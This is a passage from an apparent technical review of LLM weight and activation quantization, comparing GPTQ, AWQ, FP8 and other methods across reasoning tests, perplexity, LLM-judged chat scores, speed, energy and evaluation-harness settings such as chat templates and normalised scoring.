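The ratio varies, however. QwQ-32B lost 15.0 points on AIME and 0.4 on GSM8K with 3-bit AWQ, but 0.8 on each with 3-bit GPTQ.

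Lee and colleagues concluded that scores do not always fall the most on hard tasks. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring losses in points. Their 4-bit "GPTQ" version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 25.3 points on GSM8K and only 3.9 on MATH level 5, which is much harder. But the unquantized model scored only 4.2 on MATH level 5, so quantization removed 93% of its original score there, compared with 76% on GSM8K.

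Liu and colleagues also found that distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's solutions, withstand quantization better than models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They based this on one pair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, and used AWQ for the weight-only part. The pair also gives a clean rank reversal, because both models have 32 billion weights and come from the Qwen family, and one laboratory quantized both with groups of 128 and scored them on the same five tests.

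| Model | Unquantized | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 74.49 | 73.67 | 72.73 | 71.26 | 69.72 |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 78.02 | 76.45 | 77.92 | 72.79 | 75.84 |

AWQ does better than GPTQ on the distilled model but worse on QwQ, at both bit widths. The measured effect of training also depends on the quantization method. At 3 bits, QwQ loses more than the distilled model with AWQ (5.2 points against 3.2) but less with GPTQ (2.2 against 4.8).

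Each 3-bit ranking depends on one test. On the distilled model, AWQ's lead comes entirely from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where it scored 51.9 and GPTQ scored 41.0. On the other four tests, GPTQ averaged 0.8 points higher. On QwQ, nearly all of GPTQ's lead comes from AIME, where it solved 17 more of the 120 problems than AWQ.

### A 2026 repeat

At Meta, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five of the same models with nearly the same recipes in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. Both teams calibrated GPTQ on model-written solutions to mathematics problems and AWQ on the Pile. The table gives the 3-bit averages over the five tests.

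| Model | AWQ, 2025 | GPTQ, 2025 | AWQ, 2026 | GPTQ, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.1 | 38.1 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.5 | 58.8 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 66.6 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 46.3 | 32.7 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 72.8 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 72.6 |

The better-scoring method, AWQ or GPTQ, changed between the 2025 and 2026 studies on four of the five models. AWQ's scores differed by at most 0.8 points on every model except the smallest, while GPTQ's differed by about 3 points or more on four models. GPTQ's largest change was on Distill-Llama-8B. In the 2025 study, GPTQ lowered that model's GSM8K score from 88.8 to 48.3, but the 2026 version scored 85.4, so the earlier result was probably due to a bad conversion. The two test sets also differ slightly. The 2026 AIME scores are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that Lotfi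 and colleagues used 90 problems instead of 120.

At 4 bits, where the damage is much smaller, the two studies agree on the best method for four of the five models. Both found AWQ best on the 1.5B model and GPTQ best on the 7B, 14B and Llama-based 8B models. Agreement on four of five could easily be luck, but greater damage did not make the ranking more repeatable. It widened the gaps between methods and also made GPTQ's results less predictable.

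The 4-bit reasoning results look more like Kurtić and colleagues' open-ended tests, where GPTQ led, than Lee and colleagues' leaderboards, where AWQ usually led. In the 2025 study, GPTQ led on four of the seven models and AWQ on three. In the 2026 study, GPTQ won three times, by 2.4 to 3.0 points, and AWQ won twice, by 1.1 and 0.1 points. The calibration texts probably helped GPTQ, since they resembled the test questions more closely than the Pile did.

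Lotfi and colleagues also found that 3-bit AWQ cut the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average solution from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the model had reached the correct result and then abandoned it or never stopped. The unquantized model made 19 such errors, and the 3-bit GPTQ version made 39. Lowering the probability of 50 words such as "wait" and "alternatively" raised the AWQ version's accuracy by up to 14.2 points without changing any weights. GPTQ scored 71.6% without this adjustment, so more than half of AWQ's deficit relative to GPTQ on this test came from failing to stop.

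## Perplexity, task scores, judges and speed

The 3-bit AWQ model that gave the right answers and then kept writing might have looked better on a perplexity test. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a finished text, so the model never has to end its own output. Other studies count correct multiple-choice answers, run the model's code, have another LLM judge the output, or measure how fast the model runs. The ranking of the methods often changes with the measure, even when the quantized models are the same.

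### Perplexity against accuracy

*LLMC* (Gong, Yong and colleagues, 2024) implements many quantization methods in one toolkit and calibrates nearly all of them on the same 128 segments of the Pile. Its versions of GPTQ and AWQ matched the original code's perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B to two decimals. The table gives its results for seven small models with 4-bit weights in groups of 128. Perplexity is averaged over WikiText-2 and C4, and accuracy over eight tests.

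| Model | Perplexity, RTN | Perplexity, GPTQ | Perplexity, AWQ | Accuracy, RTN | Accuracy, GPTQ | Accuracy, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 25.29 | 22.52 | 23.81 | 45.21 | 44.15 | 44.65 |
| SmolLM-350M | 17.65 | 17.26 | 17.63 | 48.00 | 47.54 | 48.02 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 12.85 | 12.25 | 12.24 | 55.35 | 55.06 | 55.34 |
| MiniCPM-1B | 11.67 | 11.56 | 11.56 | 52.80 | 52.96 | 53.67 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 10.92 | 11.04 | 10.85 | 57.56 | 56.88 | 57.11 |
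| Qwen2-0.5B | 18.83 | 17.83 | 17.88 | 44.86 | 45.44 | 45.06 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12.94 | 12.65 | 12.79 | 52.91 | 53.61 | 53.69 |

On SmolLM-350M, GPTQ has better perplexity than AWQ (17.26 against 17.63), but AWQ has better accuracy (48.02 against 47.54). On SmolLM-135M, perplexity and accuracy give opposite rankings of the three methods. RTN has the worst perplexity on six of the seven models but the best accuracy on three.

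The accuracy gaps between GPTQ and AWQ are all below 0.8 points, and many of them may be noise. Perplexity is averaged over many tokens, so it can detect small differences that an accuracy test would miss. But the two metrics can disagree even when the perplexity gap is larger. With 3-bit weights on SmolLM-350M, RTN had worse perplexity than GPTQ (35.83 versus 24.00) but higher accuracy (45.65 versus 43.72).

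Averaging over tests also hides cases where the tests rank methods differently. On LLaMA-2-7B at 4 bits, the original AWQ and GPTQ code produced perplexities of 5.60 and 5.62. AWQ scored 3.0 points higher on MMLU and 2.6 higher on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while GPTQ scored 1.6 higher on BoolQ and 0.8 higher on PIQA.

### Why the two measures part

Perplexity depends on the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on whether the correct option beats the others. Suppose an unquantized model and two quantized versions assign these probabilities to the options of one question:

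| Model | Right option | Best wrong option | Loss on the right option (−ln p) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.92 | Right |
| Version A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | Right |
| Version B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.94 | Wrong |

Version B's loss increases far less than version A's, but version B gets the question wrong. Version A gives the right answer a much lower probability but still ranks it first.

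Perplexity also gives every token the same weight, and most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict from grammar and context. If one token in 100 depends on a fact, and quantization cuts the probability of each such token to 37% of its original value, the loss on those tokens rises by 1, but the average loss rises by only 0.01 and perplexity by 1%. A quiz with only factual questions would show far more damage.

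*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) measured this effect on four models with 4-bit or 6-bit activations. At the tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23%. Quantization was six to eight times as likely to remove a fact that none of the other models knew as one that they all knew. Perplexity ranked the quantization settings correctly but understated the size of the loss.

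Other comparisons also rank methods differently by perplexity than by task scores. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed language models for financial work and measured their perplexity on WikiText. Perplexity ranked the methods in the same order as the scores on classification tasks, but GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ and consistently did worse on questions about numbers. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles, which require very little numerical reasoning. *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) found a similar disagreement when it compared 38 GB GPTQ and AWQ versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, both at 4 bits. GPTQ had the lower perplexity, but AWQ scored higher on two sets of science questions from ARC, on Winogrande and on GPQA.

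Models with equal perplexity can have different task scores. In Kurt's comparison of llama.cpp formats on Llama-3.1-8B, three 5-bit formats all had a perplexity of 7.43 but scored 75.66, 78.47 and 79.08 on GSM8K. The unquantized model scored 77.63, less than two of the three, so part of that spread is probably chance. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small quantized models could still define rare words and found a much bigger difference. For the same perplexity signal, one model lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions as another.

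Large changes in perplexity are still informative. The most compressed format in Kurt's study had both the worst perplexity (8.96, against 7.32 unquantized) and the worst average score, and *Saying, Not Knowing* found that perplexity clearly identified the unusable models. Perplexity can detect a broken conversion, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two good ones. This weakens the original AWQ and SpQR rankings, which are based mainly on perplexity.

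Perplexity can also mislead about how well a repair to a quantized model works. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) tried to undo the damage that 3-bit quantization does to a model's performance in languages other than English. On Llama-3.2-3B, its method reversed 69% of the damage to perplexity but only 17% of the loss in accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU. On Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 63% and 28%. By perplexity, the repair worked better on Llama, but Qwen gained more correct answers.

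### Academic and open-ended tests

Kurtić and colleagues' results for GPTQ and AWQ show the same kind of disagreement, but between two kinds of task score rather than between perplexity and accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ leads by 0.23 points on the academic tests (the two leaderboards), while GPTQ leads by 2.9 points on the open-ended tests, though that lead may be within the noise. The table breaks down these scores.

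| Llama-3.1-8B | Unquantized | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic average | 50.84 | 49.82 | 50.05 |
| Open-ended average | 53.7 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 25.8 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.3 | 67.1 | 63.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 68.1 | 65.8 | 62.8 |

Most of GPTQ's lead on the open-ended tests comes from programming. The two code tests account for 7.1 of the 8.8 points that separate the methods over the three tests, and they also make up two thirds of the average. A study of the same two models with one code test and five chat tests would have reported a smaller gap.

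Quantization may harm code more because the answers are long and a single mistake can ruin one. Suppose quantization changes one token in 1,000 in a way that matters. A one-token answer would then be wrong 0.1% of the time, and a 200-token program 18% of the time. Many changes are also harmless in chat, where rewording an answer is less likely to break it than in code. Kurtić and colleagues compared the text that quantized and unquantized 8B models wrote for the same prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in words was 0.62, but the similarity in meaning was 0.95.

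Answer length cannot explain the whole split, since the leaderboards also contain tests with written answers, such as GSM8K and IFEval. Nor does AWQ always lose on code. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared AWQ models with their unquantized versions and found these changes, in points:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.70 | +0.61 | −3.04 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.6 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
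| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +2.6 | +3.0 |

Qwen3-14B lost only on code, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost on everything, and Mistral-7B gained on everything. The paper attributes the Mistral gains to noise. But if a gain of 3.0 points on HumanEval can be noise, so can a loss of 3.04 points, which is five of the test's 164 problems. The three experiments used different conditions and sample sizes, so they are better evidence that one model's pattern does not carry over to another than that AWQ hurts coding in particular.

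### One score inside an average

An average over tests can hide a large loss on one of them. In *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026), AWQ changed the scores of Llama-3.2-1B by +0.21 on ARC-Easy, +0.72 on Winogrande and −2.17 on HellaSwag. The mean change of −0.41 looks negligible.

Conversely, a single test can determine an average that the others would reverse. In Lee and colleagues' V2 results for Llama-3.1-405B, AWQ averages below GPTQ only because of IFEval. The last column below shows each test's share of that gap, which is the difference between the two methods on the test divided by six.

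| Test | Unquantized | GPTQ | AWQ | Share of AWQ's gap to GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 66.81 | 66.21 | 65.50 | −0.12 |
| GPQA | 26.25 | 23.57 | 26.50 | +0.49 |
| IFEval | 76.18 | 72.90 | 47.52 | −4.23 |
| MATH level 5 | 37.06 | 34.74 | 38.13 | +0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.01 | 59.11 | 58.63 | −0.08 |
| MuSR | 19.86 | 18.92 | 19.69 | +0.13 |
| Average | 47.70 | 45.91 | 42.66 | −3.25 |

AWQ scored 28.66 points lower than the unquantized model on IFEval, one of the six tests. That drop accounts for 4.8 of the 5.0 points by which its average fell. On the other five tests, AWQ averages 0.31 points below the unquantized model and GPTQ averages 1.49 points below it.

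Other ways of summarising the same twelve scores give different results. Each method does better on three of the six tests. The median change favours AWQ, at −0.74 against −1.63 for GPTQ. The mean favours GPTQ because one very large loss outweighs several small gains.

Whether that is right depends on what happened on IFEval. If the AWQ 405B model really follows instructions that badly, the low average is a fair warning, and dropping the test would hide the model's most important flaw. But Lee and colleagues' AWQ versions of the two 70B Llama-3 models changed by only −0.33 and +0.58 on IFEval, and the AWQ 405B model held up on the other five tests, so a fault in the conversion or in how the test prompted the model seems more likely. A reader who saw only the two averages would have no reason to look for such a fault.

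### Normalised scores and recovery

The leaderboards also rescale scores before averaging them. V1 averages plain accuracy. V2 subtracts the score that random guessing would earn and stretches the remainder to a range of 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

GPQA has four options per question, so chance is 25%, and a model with 28% accuracy gets a normalised score of 4. Each point of accuracy is worth 1.33 normalised points on GPQA and 1.11 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Normalisation makes tests with different numbers of options more comparable, but it also increases the noise in tests with few options.

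The problem gets worse when a study divides one normalised score by another. Kurtić and colleagues report "recovery", the quantized model's score as a percentage of the unquantized model's. On GPQA, their unquantized 8B model had a normalised score of 3.7 and the FP8 version 5.7, a recovery of 154%. These scores correspond to accuracies of about 27.8% and 29.3%, a difference of three questions in 200. Recovery calculated from these accuracies would be 105%.

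A near-chance score can determine the change in an average. The 8B FP8 model has a recovery of 101.2% across the V2 leaderboard, as though quantization had slightly improved it. Its gains and losses on the other five tests cancel out exactly, so the improvement comes from GPQA, where both the original and quantized models are close to guessing.

Kurtić and colleagues acknowledge that recovery is unreliable near chance level, and they also give separate figures for only the tests on which the unquantized model scores above 40. On those tests, the lowest recovery is 98.4% for FP8, 97.8% for INT8 and 98% for 4-bit weights. The filter removes the misleading ratios, but at 8B only one of the six V2 tests, IFEval, passes it. Harder tests would reveal more about a small model if it could do them. Reporting the loss in accuracy points, next to the chance level, avoids most of the problem.

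### Models as judges

Chat answers have no single correct form, so many studies use a strong LLM to grade them. Kurtić and colleagues cite 89% agreement with human rankings for Arena-Hard. MT-Bench covers eight categories, including writing, coding and reasoning, with a follow-up question in each conversation. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade their models' MT-Bench answers out of ten, then read some of its judgements themselves.

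They found several kinds of error:

- GPT-4 often gave code a lower score when it came with fewer examples or comments.
- In reasoning, GPT-4 tended to prefer short answers. The quantized models often wrote shorter ones, and their scores rose by about one point.
- GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a reasoning question, which raised the quantized models' scores.
- On some science questions, GPT-4 marked correct answers from both the original and the quantized models as wrong.

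Random mistakes by a judge mainly shrink the gaps between methods. If a method gives the better answer 60% of the time and the judge picks the wrong winner in 10% of comparisons, the method appears to win 58% of the time. Systematic preferences are worse because they can change the ranking. If one method shortens a model's answers but another does not, a judge biased toward short answers will rate the first higher for a reason unrelated to accuracy. The one-point rise in reasoning is therefore poor evidence that quantization improves reasoning.

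Judged scores can also be too close to the maximum to show differences between models. The unquantized Llama-3.3-70B scored close to 10 in the humanities and its quantized versions scored in the high nines. Lee and colleagues read the answers and could not see meaningful differences in quality.

Results on the two judged benchmarks conflict over whether GPTQ or AWQ is better. Lee and colleagues report that AWQ typically beats GPTQ on MT-Bench, as it does on their leaderboards. Kurtić and colleagues report that GPTQ beats AWQ on Arena-Hard at both 8B and 70B, though only barely at 70B. The recipes, prompts and judging procedures all differ, so these results don't establish which benchmark is at fault. The MT-Bench result does rule out the explanation that AWQ wins on multiple-choice tests and GPTQ wins whenever a model writes freely.

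MT-Bench results do not always match leaderboard results either. A quantized Llama-3.1-405B beat the unquantized Llama-3.3-70B on some leaderboard tests but scored about the same or slightly worse on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues also found larger losses in the second turn of a conversation, which single-question tests do not measure.

### Speed and cost

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed is the limit. During decoding, it generates one token at a time, and for a single user memory bandwidth is the limit, so 4-bit weights help most at this stage.

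When a GPU processes many users' requests together, it fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them, so each user's share of the fetching time falls while the arithmetic per user stays the same. Weight-only methods such as GPTQ and AWQ don't speed up the arithmetic, since the GPU expands the 4-bit weights and multiplies in 16 bits. W8A8 models use 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, according to the specifications listed in *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (Shi and Ding, 2025).

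Kurtić and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM on one NVIDIA A6000, an older workstation GPU. In the table, INT8 means W8A8 and INT4 means W4A16.

| Task (tokens in / out) | Seconds for one request: BF16 | INT8 | INT4 | Requests per second in batches: BF16 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion (256 / 1,024) | 24.5 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Docstring generation (768 / 128) | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
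| Questions with retrieved text (1,024 / 128) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Summarization (4,096 / 512) | 13.4 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

For a single request, INT4 is fastest on every task. With batched requests, INT8 is fastest on three of the four tasks, and INT4 is slightly slower than the unquantized model on two. INT4 catches up with INT8 only on code completion, where the prompt is short and the answer is long, so decoding takes most of the time.

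The same pattern holds in different software. Gong and colleagues used TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's program for serving models, on an A100 with prompts of 32,000 tokens. W8A8 sped up prefill by 20 to 30% and decoding by 40 to 60%. Weight-only 4-bit quantization gave the same gain in decoding but slowed prefill by 10%. On Drive Orin, a much smaller chip, 4-bit weights also sped up prefill.

Batching saves more money than quantization. At the rental prices Kurtić and colleagues used, one dollar bought 183 code completions from the unquantized model on the A6000 when requests ran one at a time, and about 6,800 when they ran in batches. Quantizing to INT4 raised the single-request figure only to 462. A company with enough traffic to fill its batches gains little from the format that does best on single requests.

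The 8-bit advantage in batches held for the 70B model on four H100s, where FP8 averaged 1.77 times the unquantized throughput and INT4 averaged 1.55 times. For the 405B model on sixteen H100s, INT4 was marginally ahead, by 3.09 to 3.04. For single requests to the 405B model, FP8 was faster but INT4 was cheaper. FP8 completed a piece of code in 31.7 seconds on eight GPUs, while INT4 took 37.5 seconds but needed only four GPUs, and so answered 8 requests per dollar instead of 5.

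The speed ranking changes again on CPUs. On the server CPUs that Kurt used, the llama.cpp format Q4_0 processed prompts fastest, at 97 tokens per second, but generated answers more slowly than any other quantized format, at 4.4. The smallest 3-bit format generated 9.9 tokens per second but processed prompts at 57, slower than the unquantized model's 80. A single speed figure would have to assume a fixed ratio of prompt tokens to generated tokens.

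### Energy

Shi and Ding measured latency, energy and quality together for 11 quantization methods, including AWQ, SmoothQuant and FP8 but not GPTQ or SpQR. They ran Llama-2 models and CodeLlama-34B in TensorRT-LLM on chat, code and summarization requests that arrived at a steady rate. No method was best on all three measures.

At moderate load on the 34B model, 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations gave the lowest latency. Adding a 4-bit key-value cache gave the lowest energy per token but made responses slower. Weight-only 8-bit quantization and two versions of FP8 preserved quality best, but even they lost 5 to 10% on some tasks. The 8-bit SmoothQuant models lost the most quality, whereas Kurtić and colleagues found small INT8 losses with a different recipe.

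The energy ranking also changed with the request rate. At low and middle rates, 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations often used the least energy among formats that met the latency limit, saving 20 to 50% compared with FP16. Near the highest rate the GPU could sustain, less compressed formats such as W8A8-INT used the least energy within the limit, because the heavily compressed ones no longer met it.

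Other studies reach opposite results on FP8 for a similar reason. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that FP8 cut the energy per batch for Llama 3 405B from about 45 to 32 kilojoules under its heaviest load. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that FP8 used up to 56% more energy than BF16 and took up to 26% longer with 8 to 16 requests at a time. Small batches leave much of the GPU idle, FP8 leaves even more idle, and an idle GPU still draws power. FP8 began to outperform BF16 as the batches grew. For one model, FP8 did worse at every batch size because the version of vLLM in use had to split the FP8 model's attention layers across GPUs less efficiently.

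The program that runs the model can matter as much as the bit width. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compared several 4-bit implementations with an unquantized 32-bit baseline. In one of its tests, GPTQ models were the most energy-efficient, followed closely by a format from the TorchAO library and then by AWQ models. Two other 4-bit implementations, HQQ and Quanto, used about four times as much energy as the baseline.

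## Evaluation software and prompts

The software that runs a test can change a model's accuracy scores as well as its energy use. An evaluation harness turns each test question into a prompt, sends it to the model and marks the answer. Lee and colleagues used lm-eval, an open-source harness from the research group EleutherAI. Kurtić and colleagues appear to have used a modified copy of it. The two studies' scores for the same unquantized models sometimes differ by more than 20 points. Quantization can't explain these gaps, so comparing baseline scores is the quickest way to check whether two studies measured the same thing.

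### One model, four sets of scores

The table gives published accuracies for the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Intel published its figures alongside results for MXFP versions of the model.

| Test | Lee, 2024 version | Lee, 2025 version | Kurtić | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 59.5 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 59.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.7 | 60.2 | 81.4 | – |
| GSM8K | 76.7 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
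| MMLU | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 67.6 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. The model doesn't generate text. Instead, the harness computes the probability the model assigns to each ending and picks the most probable. This puts long endings at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Normalised accuracy corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length of the ending. Suppose the right ending has 20 characters and a log-probability of −12, and a wrong one has 8 characters and a log-probability of −9. Plain accuracy picks the wrong ending, because −9 is higher. Per character, the right ending scores −0.6 and the wrong one −1.1, so normalised accuracy picks the right one.

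Lee and colleagues list normalised accuracy for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge in the 2025 version, but the 2024 scores look like plain accuracy. The other V1 scores for this model are identical in both versions, so Lee and colleagues probably rescored old outputs. Intel's 59.8 on HellaSwag is probably plain accuracy too.

The change reversed the ranking of two methods on Llama-3.1-70B. In the 2024 version by Lee and colleagues, FP8 led 4-bit AWQ on the V1 average by 74.74 to 74.66. In the 2025 version, AWQ led by 78.70 to 78.55. The scores on the other four tests are the same in both versions.

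The gap on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, comes from the form of the test. Lee and colleagues put 25 worked examples in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the answers. Kurtić and colleagues followed Meta's prompts for Llama 3.1, which list the options and ask the model to write its choice, with no worked examples. On GSM8K, Kurtić and colleagues used eight examples with step-by-step reasoning, while Lee and colleagues used five from the standard version of the test. Written answers don't always score higher. On MMLU, the two teams' scores differ by only 0.2 points, although Lee and colleagues compared probabilities and Kurtić and colleagues had the model write its answer.

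The harness also has to extract the answer from the model's output. All three GSM8K results use strict matching, which accepts a number only if it appears in a prescribed format. A looser rule accepts the last number in the output.

### Windows in a perplexity test

Perplexity tests have no prompts, but their results depend on how the program cuts a long text into windows that fit the model. The model predicts the first tokens of each window badly because it has almost no context for them. If the average loss is 3.5 on the first 100 tokens of a window and 1.7 on the rest, the perplexity is 7.78 with windows of 512 tokens, 5.98 with 2,048 and 5.72 with 4,096. Overlapping the windows, or adding a beginning-of-text marker to each one, would also change the result.

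The effects of evaluation software and prompts can be far larger than AWQ's 4-bit leads over GPTQ in the AWQ paper. But they can't explain why the AWQ and SpQR papers disagree about GPTQ on LLaMA-7B, because the two papers' unquantized baselines match.

### The IFEval gap

The two teams' normalised V2 baseline scores for the unquantized Llama-3.1 models agree almost perfectly on some tests and differ widely on others.

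| Test | How the harness scores it | 8B, Lee | 8B, Kurtić | 70B, Lee | 70B, Kurtić | 405B, Lee | 405B, Kurtić |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Probability of each option | 30.1 | 30.1 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Probability of each option | 30.9 | 30.8 | 48.0 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| GPQA | Probability of each option | 6.2 | 3.7 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 26.3 | 19.5 |
| MuSR | Probability of each option | 8.9 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
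| MATH level 5 | Written answer, four examples | 11.7 | 15.7 | 28.7 | 26.1 | 37.1 | 38.9 |
| IFEval | Written answer, no examples | 50.1 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 76.2 | 87.7 |

Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, differ by 28 points at 8B and by about 11 at the two larger sizes. At 8B, IFEval accounts for almost all of the 4.6-point difference between the teams' V2 averages, because the gaps on the other tests cancel out.

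The most likely cause of the disagreement is the chat template. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply starts. A chat program adds these markers automatically, but an evaluation harness may pass the model the bare question, which the model may continue as if it were a page of text.

Kurtić and colleagues almost certainly used the chat template. Neural Magic published a 4-bit model, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2024), whose scores match those in the study. Its command for reproducing the V2 scores turns the template on and presents worked examples as earlier turns of the conversation. Lee and colleagues probably tested without a template, since they list their random seeds, decoding settings, software versions and numbers of worked examples but no chat template, and lm-eval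 leaves it off by default.

The results across tests fit this explanation. On IFEval, the model has to write an answer and sees no examples, so without the template the prompt doesn't indicate that a reply should follow. On MATH, it also writes an answer, but the prompt includes four examples, and the gap is small and changes direction between model sizes. On BBH and MMLU-Pro, the harness only compares the probabilities of the answer options.

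Other explanations are weaker. Neural Magic's copy of lm-eval included "a few fixes" to the V2 tests, and one of them could have affected IFEval. A difference in metric is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap. A program can score IFEval by the share of prompts on which a model obeyed every instruction or by the share of individual instructions it obeyed. Several scores from each team don't correspond to a whole number of IFEval's 541 prompts, so neither team seems to report the share of prompts.

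Rerunning the unquantized 8B model on IFEval with and without the template would show whether the template is the cause, and would require generating only 1,082 answers. If the score without the template were near 50, the template would be the cause.

The prompt may also have affected the measured loss from quantization. Lee and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ models made with LLM Compressor lost 5.3, 2.8 and 3.3 points on IFEval at 8B, 70B and 405B. In Kurtić and colleagues' results, GPTQ lost 1.6 and 0.7 points at the two smaller sizes and gained 0.3 at 405B. The recipes differ, so the prompt may not be the whole reason, but a quantized model could plausibly be more likely than the original to misread a question given without the template. The 405B AWQ model's 28.7-point loss on IFEval would be worth measuring again with the template on.

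### The 405B baseline that its quantized versions beat

In Lee and colleagues' 2025 results, the unquantized Llama-3.1-405B scores 83.98 on MMLU. The FP8 version scores 85.91, the 4-bit GPTQ version 85.79 and the AWQ version 85.71. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so each quantized model answered roughly 250 more questions correctly than the original.

Quantization almost certainly didn't cause this gain. The three methods change the weights in different ways, so there is no reason to expect the same gain from each. On the 8B and 70B models, the same team found that FP8 changed the MMLU score by less than half a point, while 4-bit weights always lowered it. Kurtić and colleagues' quantized 405B models all scored within 0.3 points of their baseline of 87.4. A much simpler explanation is that the three quantized models ran in one setup and the baseline in another.

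Lee and colleagues write that they "did not measure the original model accuracy" at 405B because the tests would have taken more than 30 days. Kurtić and colleagues criticised the 2024 tables for omitting this baseline. The 2025 tables include it, but the text still says it was not measured. Either the team took the scores from elsewhere, or it measured them later without updating the text.

The IFEval score suggests the second possibility. The 405B baseline scores 76.2, close to the team's own 75.5 for the 70B model and far below the 87.7 that Kurtić and colleagues reported. Whoever ran the test probably used the same kind of prompt as Lee and colleagues.

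Even so, Lee and colleagues could hardly have run the baseline in the same way as the quantized models. The 16-bit baseline takes 810 GB, and the largest of their four servers had eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in total. The FP8 and 4-bit versions take 405 and 203 GB and fit on that server. The baseline would have needed several servers, or software that keeps part of the model outside GPU memory. They mention switching from vLLM to a slower library, Accelerate, when vLLM could not run a model.

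Newer software is a less likely cause. The FP8 and GPTQ scores on MMLU date from the 2024 version, when the team used vLLM 0.5.4, and the later appendix lists vLLM 0.6.6. But the AWQ score is new in the 2025 version, and it agrees with the two older scores rather than the baseline.

Mixing scores from two evaluation setups can make quantization appear to improve a model, even when both sets come from one laboratory. For Llama-3.1-70B, Kurtić and colleagues report MMLU scores of 83.8 for the unquantized model and 83.6 for 4-bit GPTQ in their main results. In their comparison of GPTQ with AWQ, the same two models score 82.37 and 82.03, although each model's scores on the other six V1 tests are the same in both places. Comparing the unquantized model's score from the second pair with the GPTQ score from the first would suggest that quantization added 1.2 points.

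A copying error can have the same effect. In Lee and colleagues' 2024 version, the unquantized Gemma-7B scores 27.46 on HellaSwag, while the two 4-bit models score 54.46 and 54.91, about twice as high. The unquantized model's GSM8K score, in the next column, is 27.45, which suggests a copying error. In the 2025 version, the unquantized model scores 72.06 on HellaSwag, ahead of both quantized models, and GPTQ's 4.3-point gain on the V1 average becomes a 0.4-point loss.

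The 405B anomaly affects the claim that FP8 and AWQ slightly improved the model. If the baseline had scored about 85.9 on MMLU, its V1 average would be 82.2 instead of 81.89, and the reported gains of 0.30 for FP8 and 0.31 for AWQ would disappear. The anomaly doesn't affect the ranking of the quantized models, including SmoothQuant's large deficit to FP8, because that ranking doesn't depend on the baseline.

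### When the harness changes the ranking

A harness that shifts every score by the same amount does not change the ranking. Between Kurtić and colleagues' two sets of MMLU scores, the unquantized model and the GPTQ version both shifted by about 1.5 points. The measured loss from quantization was 0.2 points in one set and 0.3 in the other.

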